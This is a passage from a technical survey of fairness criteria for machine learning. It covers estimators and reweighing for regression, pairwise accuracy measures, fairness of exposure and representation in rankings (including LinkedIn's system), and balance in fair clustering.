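Part of the problem is that odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. A probability of 0.999 gives odds of 999, and 0.9999 gives odds of 9,999, so a few people can dominate the average. For one model on the crime data, logistic regression assigned 112 communities a probability above 0.999, and the ratio for independence was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 reduced it to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94. The last figure must be too low, because exact ratios average 1 over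 group 0, whatever the disparity, and at least 1 over group 1.

Almajed and colleagues also made 40 artificial datasets for which they could calculate the correct value for independence. When the two groups overlapped a lot, the estimators ranked the datasets almost correctly. When the groups' means were between 3 and 3.9 standard deviations apart, the polynomial kernel's ranking correlated at −0.21 with the correct one. Capping probabilities at 0.99 restored close agreement on the artificial data, but on the real datasets it sometimes helped, sometimes did nothing and sometimes made things worse.

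The strong agreement among logistic regression, ridge and lasso is not evidence that they are right, because all three can miss the same disparities. The two groups of job candidates from earlier have scores with the same mean but different spreads. Logistic regression on the score can only learn whether a higher score makes a candidate more or less likely to belong to one of the groups. With equal means it learns neither, so it gives everyone the same probability of belonging to that group, and the independence ratio is exactly 1. Yet the groups have very different chances of passing a high cut-off. A kernel version could detect the difference in spread. Mutual information would probably be less affected by extreme odds, because it uses logarithms, but with the same classifier it would miss the same disparities.

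An audit that relies on one estimator can therefore rank model A as fairer than model B when another reasonable estimator would reverse the order. An organisation could also try several estimators and publish the result it prefers. At a minimum, an audit should name its estimator, show results from a few quite different ones, and test them on artificial data with a known answer. A finding of unfairness also deserves more trust than a finding of fairness. If the full classifier clearly beats the outcome-only one on people neither was trained on, the prediction probably reveals something about the group. If it doesn't, the system may be fair or the classifier may be poor, and Xi and Yu acknowledge that it is hard to tell which.

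### FairReweighing and continuous attributes

Classifiers can guess someone's sex or ethnicity, but age is a number. Xi and Yu therefore replace the two classifiers with linear regressions that predict age, one from the true outcome and the other from the outcome and the prediction. They assume normally distributed errors and use the mutual information formula as before, with probability densities in place of probabilities. The result simplifies to

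$$\hat{C}_{\mathrm{sep}}=\log\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{outcome}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{full}}},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the typical size of a regression's errors. If the true outcome predicts age to within 15 years and adding the prediction narrows this to 13, the measure is about 0.14. Because the regressions are linear, the measure can miss a model that underestimates both the youngest and the oldest people. There also seems to be a slip in the paper. Where the smaller regression should use the true outcome, the detailed formula uses the prediction, and that would measure sufficiency instead.

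Xi and Yu also propose a way to reduce violations of separation, called FairReweighing. It gives each training example the weight

$$W(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}.$$

The method gives a weight above 1 to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. For example, if 20% of people are in group b and 10% have high salaries, 2% should be in both categories. If only 1% are, each of those people gets a weight of 2. For numeric outcomes, the method estimates the densities in the formula by counting nearby examples or by smoothing the data. Any regression model that accepts weights can then train on the weighted data.

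Xi and Yu prove that the trained model satisfies separation on its training data if, among people with the same true outcome, the other features are unrelated to the group. This is a strong assumption, since men and women who earn $50,000, for instance, would need to have the same mix of occupations and working hours. Xu uses the same assumption in part of his theory and acknowledges that it may not hold for raw data. Even when it holds, the guarantee adds little, because a model that ignores the group would also satisfy separation. Its predictions would depend only on features that are unrelated to the group once the outcome is known.

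So the case for FairReweighing rests on the experiments, which used linear regression and averaged 20 random splits of each dataset. These are the results for race with the version that counts nearby examples:

| Data and treatment | Squared error | Ratio for separation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, none | 0.073 | 1.240 | 0.056 |
| Law school, FairReweighing | 0.074 | 1.032 | 0.014 |
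| Crime, none | 0.020 | 1.579 | 0.191 |
| Crime, FairReweighing | 0.024 | 1.099 | 0.022 |

When Xi and Yu treated the share of black residents in each community as a continuous attribute, reweighing lowered their measure from 0.205 to 0.011. This means the full regression's typical error was about 19% smaller than the other regression's before reweighing and about 1% smaller afterward. On artificial data about how high people can jump, the measure for age fell from 0.124 to 0.005.

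FairReweighing also did better on separation than three earlier methods, though Xi and Yu note that none of them was designed for this criterion. Their results don't include a model that simply leaves out the sensitive attribute, an important comparison given the theorem. The law school and crime datasets are also two of the three on which Almajed and colleagues found that estimators disagreed. The large drops in the table may well be real, but on the crime data FairReweighing's ratio was 1.099 and the best earlier method's was 1.130, and I wouldn't expect so small a lead to hold under a different estimator.

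Xi and Yu write of fairness in regression that "no consensus on its formulation has yet emerged". In a later paper with two other researchers, they say that regression still has no reliable measure of separation, because the mutual information measures depend on additional predictors.

### Comparing pairs of people

Pairwise criteria avoid the problem by comparing two people with different true outcomes and checking whether the model puts them in the right order. This doesn't require people with the same outcome or density estimation.

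Narasimhan and colleagues define the pairwise accuracy for groups a and b as

$$A_{a>b}=P\big(f(x)>f(x')\mid y>y',\ x\in a,\ x'\in b\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's prediction. This is how often the model is right when the person with the higher outcome belongs to group a and the other person to group b. Suppose a lender predicts how much four people can repay:

| Person | Can repay | Prediction |
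|---|---|---|
| Ann, group a | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| Beth, group b | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bill, group b | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Adam, group a | $6,000 | $9,000 |

Ann can repay more than Beth and Bill, and the model puts her above both, so $A_{a>b}$ is 100%. Beth and Bill can both repay more than Adam, but the model puts only Beth above him, so $A_{b>a}$ is 50%. The model orders each group correctly, so checking the groups separately would find nothing wrong. But across groups, the person who can repay more is less likely to be ranked higher if they are in group b.

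Pairwise equal opportunity requires the accuracy to be the same for every combination of groups, including pairs within a group. Looser versions cover only the cross-group pairs, only the within-group pairs, or each group's average. Pairwise statistical parity ignores true outcomes and requires each group to have the higher prediction in half of the cross-group pairs. The lender fails this too, because group a has the higher prediction in three of the four. These criteria assume that people want higher predictions (or lower ones, as with a risk score). Narasimhan and colleagues offer a symmetric version for cases where people want accurate predictions instead.

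For a continuous attribute such as age, the model should be equally accurate when comparing two people whether the older or the younger one has the higher outcome, so it doesn't need age brackets. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model to meet this condition for the share of black residents in the crime data, the accuracy gap fell from 33 to 3 percentage points, while the squared error rose from 0.021 to 0.028. For men and women in the law school data, the cross-group gap fell from 30 to 2 points with almost no increase in error.

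Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose a cross-group measure for numeric scores that predict yes-or-no outcomes. It calculates how often a random person with the good outcome in one group scores better than a random person with the bad outcome in the other, then compares this rate with the rate when the groups are swapped. They trained a model on the COMPAS data and found similar accuracy within each group, at 0.737 for black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But the model ranked black defendants who didn't reoffend as safer than white defendants who reoffended in only 60.4% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With the groups swapped, the figure was 81.3%.

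The score was calibrated within each group, so this is a version of the familiar conflict between calibration and equal errors when base rates differ. Kallus and Zhou present their measure as a way to diagnose problems and doubt that adjusting the scores to close the gap is always appropriate.

### Asking people for comparisons

Sometimes nobody has recorded the true outcomes, and human judges have to supply them. People tend to be more consistent when they say which of two items is better than when they rate each one. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, therefore define a criterion that needs only such comparisons. Given which member of a pair truly ranks higher, the order in which the model puts them should be unrelated to their groups:

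$$C_{ij}\perp A_{ij}\mid Y_{ij}.$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the true order of people $i$ and $j$, $C_{ij}$ is the model's order, and $A_{ij}$ is the pair of their groups. In practice, this means equal pairwise accuracy for every combination of groups, as in pairwise equal opportunity.

For yes-or-no decisions, Xi and colleagues prove that comparative separation is equivalent to ordinary separation. The model orders a pair correctly if it predicts yes for the person who should get a yes and no for the other, so its accuracy is one group's true positive rate times the other's true negative rate. The bank in the opening example, with rates of 80% and 90% in both groups, has an accuracy of 72% for every combination of groups. An auditor needs about twice as many pairs as individual labels for the same statistical power because, if both answers are equally common, half of all random pairs have the same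 true answer and can't be used.

The proof doesn't cover numeric outcomes. Xi and colleagues tested the criterion on 284 software tasks of two kinds, with a model that predicted how much effort each task would take. FairReweighing cut the mutual information from 0.011 to 0.006, but the share of tests that detected a violation of comparative separation fell only from 33.4% to 31.3%. The researchers suggest that either the model had little bias to begin with or the two criteria aren't equivalent for numeric outcomes.

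Separation doesn't guarantee equal pairwise accuracy. Suppose half of group a can repay $20,000 and half $11,000, while half of group b can repay $13,000 and half $4,000. For everyone, the model's prediction is equally likely to be $3,000 too high or $3,000 too low. Separation holds because the errors don't depend on the group. When one person from each group is compared and the person from group a can repay more, the difference is at least $7,000, so errors of this size never reverse the order. When the person from group b can repay more, the amounts are $13,000 and $11,000, a difference of only $2,000, and the model gets the order wrong a quarter of the time. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 100% in the first case and 75% in the second.

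The reverse can also happen, because the order of predictions doesn't reflect the size of their errors. A new model might predict Ann's and Adam's amounts exactly but predict $7,000 for Beth and $6,500 for Bill, which are $3,000 and $1,500 too low. Every pair would be in the right order, so the model would meet every pairwise criterion that uses true outcomes. The errors do no harm if the lender only wants to know whom to serve first. But if it lends the predicted amounts, both members of group b get smaller loans than they could repay.

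Narasimhan and colleagues suggest giving pairs more weight when their true outcomes are further apart. This would make serious misorderings count for more, but it wouldn't help Beth and Bill, whose pairs are all in the right order. An auditor could also compare only pairs with similar differences in outcome, which would fix the example with the $3,000 errors. But exact matches in difference are as rare as exact matches in income, so the auditor would have to sort the differences into bins.

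## Ranking: positions, attention and merit

A ranking puts people or things in order, as when a recruitment site lists applicants for an employer. The pairwise criteria from the previous section also work for rankings, and *MANI-Rank* (Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison, 2022) uses a version of pairwise statistical parity. But such criteria count a swap between places 1 and 2 the same as a swap between places 201 and 202, even though few employers read as far as place 201.

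As with the lender's hardship fund, one applicant can move up a list only if another moves down. A place on the list helps an applicant only if employers look there, so whether a list is fair depends partly on how people read it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) therefore holds that fairness definitions made for classifiers "transfer imperfectly" to shortlists.

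*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six applicants for a software engineering job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance is best for the employers, but it puts all three men above all three women even though the groups' average scores differ by only 0.03.

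### Representation at the top of the list

The simplest way to check a ranking is to count how many members of each group are in the first $k$ places, the "top $k$". *Fairness in Ranking* describes an admissions officer who will interview the top four of eight applicants, four men and four women. By score, the top four are three men and one woman. Requiring a proportional share replaces the lowest-scoring of those men, who scored 10, with a woman who scored 8. The two women could still be in places 3 and 4, which matters if the officer interviews in order and stops once the admission slots are filled. The officer may so want proportional shares in every prefix of the list, meaning the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. This moves the highest-scoring woman up to place 2.

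Exact proportions are impossible in most prefixes, since nobody can fill half of the first place. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, handle this with a statistical test:

1. Choose a minimum share $p$ for the protected group. It can come from a law or a voluntary commitment. For example, Spain requires at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts to be women.
2. For each prefix, count the protected people in it. Call the number $m$.
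3. Calculate how likely it is that $k$ tosses of a coin, each with probability $p$ of picking a protected person, would pick $m$ or fewer.
4. Reject the list as unfair if this probability is at or below a threshold $\alpha$ for any prefix.

The probability in step 3 is

$$F(m;k,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{k}{i}p^i(1-p)^{k-i}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a list can start with three men but not four, because three tosses all pick men 12.5% of the time and four do so only 6.25% of the time. The test requires at least one woman in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The list of six applicants passes, even though all the men are above all the women.

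Zehlike and colleagues also give an algorithm for repairing a list that fails the test. It fills the places from the top, each time taking the best remaining candidate, or the best remaining protected candidate if the test requires one. Within each group, candidates stay in order of score.

Whether a list passes depends heavily on the choice of $p$. In January 2017, Zehlike and colleagues collected search results from XING, a job platform popular in German-speaking countries. The top ten economists and the top ten copywriters each included one woman, and the top ten market research analysts included two men. According to their table of minimum numbers, all three lists pass with $p=0.3$, only the analysts' list passes with 0.4, and none passes with 0.5.

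Testing many prefixes also raises the risk of a false alarm. A list made by fair coin tosses has at most a 10% chance of failing at any one prefix, but about a 13% chance of failing somewhere in the first ten, and the risk grows with the length of the list. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the threshold for each test. With $p=0.5$, it falls to 0.0207 for a list of 100 people and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. This weakens protection at the top of the list, where it matters most. Men can take all of the first five places in a list of 100, and all of the first six in a list of 1,000.

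The coin-toss model assumes an endless supply of candidates. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) adapts the test to a finite pool, using the probabilities of drawing people without putting them back. If someone draws three of the six applicants at random, the chance that all three are men is 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, or 5%, instead of the 12.5% for coin tosses. At a threshold of 10%, the men-first list passes the original test and fails this one, at least before any correction for repeated testing.

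### Exposure depends on how people read

Representation tests treat all places within a prefix alike. Exposure-based criteria give each place a weight for the attention it is assumed to receive. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the system puts applicant $i$ in place $j$, and $v_j$ is the attention that place $j$ gets, then

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j.$$

For a single fixed list, an applicant's exposure is just the attention their place gets. Singh and Joachims use a curve that is standard in the evaluation of search engines, $v_j = 1/\log_2(1+j)$. The six places then get 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less. (Singh and Joachims put the difference at 30%, which doesn't match their curve.)

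Employers may not read this way. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, list several other models that researchers use. In one, attention falls by a constant factor with each place, and in another, a reader is likely to stop after finding something relevant. The table compares four reading habits for the men-first list and for a mixed list (man, woman, woman, man, man, woman). Each cell gives the men's average exposure, the women's average exposure, and the ratio of women's to men's.

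| How employers read | Men first | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Attention follows the logarithmic curve | 0.71, 0.39 (ratio 0.55) | 0.61, 0.50 (ratio 0.82) |
| Attention halves with each place | 0.58, 0.07 (ratio 0.13) | 0.40, 0.26 (ratio 0.66) |
| Each employer stops at the first relevant applicant | 0.41, 0.004 (ratio 0.01) | 0.34, 0.08 (ratio 0.24) |
| Employers read the first three equally and no further | 1, 0 (ratio 0) | 0.33, 0.67 (ratio 2) |

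When the men are listed first, the women get less attention however employers read the list, but the gap ranges from moderate to total. For the mixed order, the verdict depends on how employers read. If an auditor applies the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the mixed list passes under the logarithmic curve and fails if attention halves with each place. If employers read exactly three applicants, the women get twice as much attention as the men.

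A company can estimate its own attention curve by experimenting with the order of results. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) points to research showing that an item's exposure depends on its visual attractiveness as well as its position, which makes the exposure produced by some lists uncertain. In a case study of LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" profile recommendations, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) warns that more exposure isn't always better, because recommending someone too often can bring them spam and unwanted connection requests.

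### Equal exposure, and exposure in proportion to relevance

Singh and Joachims define demographic parity as equal average exposure across groups. No fixed ranking of the six applicants achieves this under the logarithmic curve. The group with first place has an average exposure of at least 0.58, even if its other two members take the last two places, while the other group's average is at most 0.52.

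Showing different lists to different employers solves the problem. If half of them see the men first and half see the women first, both groups average 0.55. Singh and Joachims find the most useful mixture of lists as follows:

1. Treat the probabilities $P_{ij}$ as unknowns. For each applicant they must add up to one, and for each place they must too.
2. Find the probabilities that give employers the highest total of relevance times attention, subject to the fairness condition. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.
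3. Split the result into a small number of ordinary lists, each with its own probability.
4. Show each employer one of these lists at random. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the choice to the user's identity, so that repeating a search gives the same order.

For six applicants with nearly equal relevance, equal exposure lowered the usefulness of the ranking by 0.4%, from 3.819 to 3.803. If the women's relevance scores were instead 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the ranking would lose about a fifth of its usefulness, because equal exposure gives the women as much attention as the men regardless of relevance.

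The alternative is to make each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance:

$$\frac{\text{average exposure of group a}}{\text{average relevance of group a}}=\frac{\text{average exposure of group b}}{\text{average relevance of group b}}.$$

Under this criterion, a small difference in relevance leads to a small difference in exposure. The men's average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76, so the men should get about 4% more exposure. Putting the men first for 53% of employers and the women first for the other 47% achieves this.

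Sometimes even a mixture of lists can't satisfy the criterion. Under the logarithmic curve, the men get at most 1.82 times the women's exposure, even if they always rank first. If the women's scores were close to zero, the men's relevance would be about 40 times as high, and under the criterion the women would be overexposed even in the last three places. Singh and Joachims note that adding candidates from neither group can widen the range of possible ratios.

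They also propose that each group's click rate be proportional to its relevance, assuming the chance of a click is exposure times relevance. This can conflict with proportional exposure. Suppose everyone in one group has a relevance of 0.8 and everyone in the other has 0.4. Exposure in proportion to relevance gives the first group twice the exposure and four times the clicks, because relevance affects clicks both directly and through exposure. The first group would get only twice the clicks if both groups had the same exposure.

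### Sharing attention over time

Mixing lists can equalize groups while leaving individuals unequal. If the order of the men never changes, the third man gets much less attention than the first, although he is almost as relevant. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) therefore require the attention each person receives to be proportional to their relevance. A single ranking can't do this because two equally relevant people can't share a position, so the requirement applies to each person's total attention and relevance over a series of rankings.

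Suppose a holiday site always ranks the same two hosts. Host X has 60% of the relevance and host Y has 40%, while first place gets 80% of the attention and second place gets 20%. The method works through the rankings one at a time, each time choosing the order that brings accumulated attention closest to accumulated relevance:

| Ranking | First place | Attention so far, X and Y | Relevance so far, X and Y |
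|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 2 | Y | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.2 and 0.8 |
| 3 | X | 1.8 and 1.2 | 1.8 and 1.2 |

After three rankings, each host has received attention exactly proportional to their relevance. If this holds for individuals, it also holds for groups, because a group's attention and relevance are the sums of its members'.

Biega and colleagues also let the designer limit how much quality any single ranking can lose. Putting Y first in the second ranking keeps about 90% of its quality on their measure, so a 95% minimum would rule it out. The strictest limit allows only swaps between people with equal scores.

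This approach suits hosts and drivers, who appear in many rankings, better than applicants for a single vacancy. An employer who hires from the first list won't run a second one, so the person who was due to come first next time has lost the job. *What's in a Query* (2025) adds up attention and relevance over a sequence of different queries, which gives more opportunities to make up for a low place. But an attention total doesn't show which searches the attention came from, and coming first in a search for an unpaid internship may do little to make up for coming last in a search for a well-paid post.

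### Which parts of the three criteria survive

Representation in every prefix is close to independence. If members of every group have the same chance of being in the top $k$, whatever $k$ is, a person's position is unrelated to their group. Similarly, independence in regression requires equal shares of each group above every threshold. Independence concerns probabilities, but a single list has only one order, so the test by Zehlike and colleagues checks whether that order could plausibly have come from a fair random process. The test doesn't check for over-representation of the protected group, and its minimum share needn't match the group's share of applicants, so passing it doesn't establish independence.

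Equal exposure is weaker than independence, just as equal average predictions are. Two groups could have the same average exposure even if one has a few members at the top and the rest at the bottom while the other fills the middle.

Raj and Ekstrand describe exposure in proportion to relevance as the ranking version of equal opportunity. This works well for individuals, because two equally relevant people then get the same attention over time, whatever their groups. The group version does not guarantee this. If one group has members with relevance 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has two members with 0.5, their average relevance is equal, so the criterion requires equal exposure for the two groups. It would be satisfied even if the person with 0.1 got most of the first group's exposure. Proportionality also specifies how much more exposure a relevance of 0.8 should get than 0.4, which separation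 does not.

Raj and Ekstrand also describe a measure by Diaz and colleagues that is closer to separation. It compares each person's or group's exposure with what it would be if the system always sorted by relevance and broke ties at random. The result for the six applicants depends on how fine the relevance grades are. With scores to two decimal places there are no ties, so the men-first list counts as perfectly fair. If all six are graded only as "qualified", the ideal is a random order, and the same list counts as very unfair.

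None of these exposure criteria corresponds to sufficiency. The natural way to apply sufficiency is to require that the scores be calibrated within each group before sorting. The six applicants' scores could be perfectly calibrated and still produce the 45% gap in exposure. Another option is to require that people ranked in the same place be equally relevant across groups. But each ranking has only one person in each place, so an auditor would have to combine many searches, and tenth place means something different in a strong pool of applicants than in a weak one.

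### Does relevance measure merit?

Criteria that use relevance assume that relevance fairly measures what people deserve. Biega and colleagues base their argument for proportional attention on equity, a principle of distributive justice that rewards should match contributions. They use the system's own relevance scores as the best available stand-in for worthiness.

Those scores may contain the bias that an audit is meant to detect. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that bias among 3% of employers could explain the women's slightly lower relevance. If the six applicants were equally good and 3% of employers never considered a woman, the women's scores would be lower by about as much as in the example. Proportional exposure would then pass this bias on, though it would stop a 4% disadvantage in relevance from growing into a 45% disadvantage in exposure. Zehlike and colleagues give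 the example of pilots who get fewer chances to fly because they are black. These pilots accumulate fewer flight hours, so a ranking by flight hours treats them as less qualified.

Using the system's own scores also makes the check circular. Suppose a site scores women at half their true relevance and then gives them half the exposure of equally relevant men. Measured against the site's scores, this is not a violation. Using employers' clicks instead doesn't solve the problem, because employers may also be biased and applicants who are seen less get fewer clicks.

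Equal exposure ignores relevance, so it treats all the ranked people as equally deserving. *Fairness in Ranking* links it to the view that groups are equal in what really matters and that measured differences between them reflect earlier bias. Proportional exposure accepts the measured relevance and corrects only for the uneven attention that positions receive. Singh and Joachims point out that if all the relevant people belong to one group and the other is very large, equal exposure makes the list nearly useless to employers. Biega and colleagues favour proportionality, but they recommend equal attention when the ranking may be biased in a way nobody can confidently correct, and for a list of election candidates, where no query defines who is relevant.

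The choice of criterion therefore depends on where the differences in relevance come from, which can't be determined from the ranking alone. Proportional exposure seems most defensible when someone other than the system has judged relevance, for example with a blind skills test.

Another approach, now common in tests of hiring software, changes only the apparent group, so merit doesn't have to be scored. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compares two versions of the same profile against an unchanged set of competitors. It records how many places the profile moves, in which direction, and whether both versions reach the top $k$. Since the qualifications are identical, a consistent shift in favour of one group is hard to justify by merit. But the test can't detect disadvantages that are already in the qualifications, like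 the pilots' missing flight hours. The number of places is also only a rough measure of harm, because falling from place 2 to place 12 matters more than falling from 202 to 212. The paper leaves exposure-weighted versions of the measure to future work.

### LinkedIn's rankings

LinkedIn has published unusually detailed information about fairness in a ranking system that people use at scale. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a rule for its Talent Search, which recruiters use to find candidates. If a group should make up a share $p$ of the results, its number in the first $k$ places must be $pk$, rounded either down or up:

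$$\lfloor pk\rfloor \le \text{count in top } k \le \lceil pk\rceil\quad\text{for every } k.$$

For Talent Search, each group's desired share is its share of the candidates who match the search. The algorithm fills the list from the top. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

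This rule is stricter than the test by Zehlike and colleagues, and the men-first list breaks it at place 2. The algorithm would produce the order man, woman, man, woman, man, woman. The women would still get 25% less exposure on average than the men under the logarithmic curve, because a man comes first in every pair. Repeating the search wouldn't close this gap, since the same man would be first each time.

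Geyik and colleagues measure violations with "skew", the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top $k$ to its desired share. A negative skew means the group is under-represented. If men should make up 40% but hold 20 of the first 100 places, their skew is $\ln 0.5$, about −0.69. The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. Geyik and colleagues also define a single measure for the whole list, which adds up the differences between actual and desired shares in every prefix, with less weight on longer prefixes. This measure doesn't show which group is under-represented, and they acknowledge that it is harder to interpret.

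In a live experiment, the algorithm nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, with no statistically significant change in LinkedIn's business measures. The company then introduced it for all users of LinkedIn Recruiter. The result shows that the system met LinkedIn's own target, but it does not show that more women were hired.

For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues ran identical searches on five consecutive days and inferred candidates' gender and race from their profiles. Minority groups were under-represented near the top in many searches. Candidates from some groups also changed position more from day to day, which can reduce their chances if a recruiter returns to the list later in the week.

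The audit doesn't prove that LinkedIn's rule failed. The inferred labels contain errors, and the system may have changed since 2019. The rule also permits some under-representation, because a group that makes up 3% of the matching candidates needn't appear in the first 33 places. The desired share is based on the matching candidates, so the rule doesn't correct for an earlier search stage that finds too few women.

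Behzad and colleagues report that LinkedIn's relevance score combines how qualified a candidate seems with how likely they are to respond to a recruiter. The likelihood of a response is useful to recruiters, but it is hardly merit. Behzad and colleagues also report that LinkedIn's more recent work evaluates its systems with predictive parity, which is part of sufficiency. Predictive parity can give a different result from the 2019 rule. If the six applicants' scores are accurate, it allows all the men to be ranked first.

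### Dozens of measures that disagree

Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023), in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*, report that surveys of ranking and recommendation have found more than 60 variants of fairness definitions and more than 40 fairness measures. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) proposes 13 properties that such measures should have and finds that existing measures satisfy only some of them.

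Raj and Ekstrand applied several measures to book recommendations from four algorithms, with women as the protected group of authors, and to three sets of results from academic search competitions, with 14, 23 and 5 systems. The measures often ranked the same systems differently, and pairs of measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The book comparison is weak evidence by itself because four systems can be ordered in only 24 ways, but the measures also disagreed on the larger sets.

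Some disagreement between measures is expected, because only some of them use relevance. But the same measure can also give opposite results when its target changes. Raj and Ekstrand compared each group's share of exposure with two targets, the group's share of all items and an equal split. Women wrote about 8% of the books whose author's gender was known, so a list that gave women 25% of the exposure would favour them under the first target and men under the second.

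Other problems are practical. Ratios become infinite or undefined when a group has no relevant items, and many items have no recorded group. Raj and Ekstrand had to drop one well-known family of prefix measures because of missing data and special cases. They recommend measures that can handle several groups and different attention curves, while acknowledging that they don't yet know which design choices cause the disagreements. (Some measures of recommendation fairness also have misleading score ranges.)

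Recent work tends to combine measures instead of choosing one. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) distinguishes group, exposure and pairwise fairness. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which covers monitoring of hiring systems in use, measures each group's share of the applicants, the attention and the top $k$, along with demographic parity and equal opportunity in the final decisions. For the six applicants, such monitoring would show that women are 50% of the pool but get 36% of the attention under the logarithmic curve. An employer can understand both figures without knowing the formula, although the second depends on the assumed curve.

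### Fairness to the people who read the list

All the criteria so far protect the people or items being ranked, but a ranking can also be unfair to its users. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, distinguishes item-side fairness, usually about exposure, from user-side fairness, usually about how good the recommendations are for different users. For example, a music service could give male and female artists equal exposure and still recommend much better songs to young listeners than to old ones.

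On a job platform, the same person can be an item when recruiters search for candidates and a user when looking for vacancies. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports what people involved in hiring want to measure. One suggestion was the percentage of available job seekers whom the system ever recommends, which exposure averages can hide. The study also suggests comparing the average number of contacted candidates across groups of companies, which concerns fairness to employers.

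Treating applicants fairly can make results uneven for companies. Random lists give applicants fair exposure on average over many searches, but a small company may search only once. With the six nearly equal applicants, it hardly matters which list the company gets. If the groups differ greatly in relevance, equal exposure means that some companies will see mostly unsuitable people at the top, while others get a much better list from the same search.

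## Clustering: fairness without a correct answer

Clustering puts similar people or things into groups. These groups have no order, unlike a ranked list, where people usually know which places they would prefer. Companies use clustering to divide customers into segments, and planners use it to decide where to put clinics or schools.

### How clustering works, and what is missing

The most widely used method is k-means. It treats each person as a point, described by numbers such as age and income. The user chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm looks for $k$ centres that make the total squared distance as small as possible:

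$$\text{cost}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i,c_i)^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is person $i$'s point, $c_i$ is the centre of their cluster and $d$ is the distance between the two. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, describe the usual procedure, called Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Pick $k$ centres at random.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.
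4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

Two related methods use the same idea with a different cost. k-median adds up the plain distances, and k-center counts only the largest one.

Dickerson and colleagues distinguish two uses of clustering. In planning, the centres are real places such as fire stations and the distance is the length of a journey, so keeping distances small is the goal itself. In data analysis, a centre is a typical member of the cluster and the distance measures how badly it represents someone, so keeping distances small is only a stand-in for finding real structure in the data.

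As with the lender's customer segments, there is no true cluster for each person, and no cluster is favourable until someone decides what happens to its members. That rules out separation, sufficiency and equal opportunity. An analyst could take an outcome from another source, such as whether each customer repaid a loan, and compare it between groups within each cluster. But the algorithm wasn't designed to predict repayment, so a difference between groups wouldn't be an error.

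Independence can be defined without a true outcome or a favourable answer, and renumbering the clusters doesn't affect it. The best-known fairness criterion for clustering is a version of independence.

### Balance

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, first presented at a conference in 2017, proposed this criterion, and Setzu and Guidotti (2025), in *Fair Clustering with Clusterlets*, report that most work on fair clustering still relies on it. For two groups, red and blue, the balance of a cluster $C$ is

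$$\text{balance}(C)=\min\left(\frac{\text{red}}{\text{blue}},\ \frac{\text{blue}}{\text{red}}\right),$$

where "red" and "blue" are the numbers of points of each colour in the cluster. A cluster of 20 women and 40 men has a balance of 0.5, and a cluster of men only has a balance of 0. The balance of a whole clustering is that of its worst cluster.

A clustering can't be more balanced than the population. If there are two men for every woman, the highest possible balance is 0.5. The clustering reaches it only if every cluster has exactly two men per woman, because a cluster with fewer men per woman would leave more than two per woman somewhere else. Knowing which cluster someone is in then reveals nothing about their sex, which is independence with the cluster label in place of the prediction:

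$$P(C=j\mid A=a)=P(C=j\mid A=b)\quad\text{for every cluster } j.$$

When the groups are equal in size, a cluster's balance is also its impact ratio. If there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a cluster of 300 women and 500 men contains 30% of the women and 50% of the men, so its balance and impact ratio are both 0.6. When the group sizes differ, a balance score means little by itself. A score of 0.11 is perfect if there are nine men for every woman overall, but poor if there are as many women as men.

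Exact proportions are often impossible. With 101 women and 100 men, the only clustering that achieves them puts everybody in one cluster. Most later work therefore sets a lower bound $\ell_a$ and an upper bound $u_a$ on each group's share of every cluster:

$$\ell_a\,|C|\ \le\ |C\cap a|\ \le\ u_a\,|C|.$$

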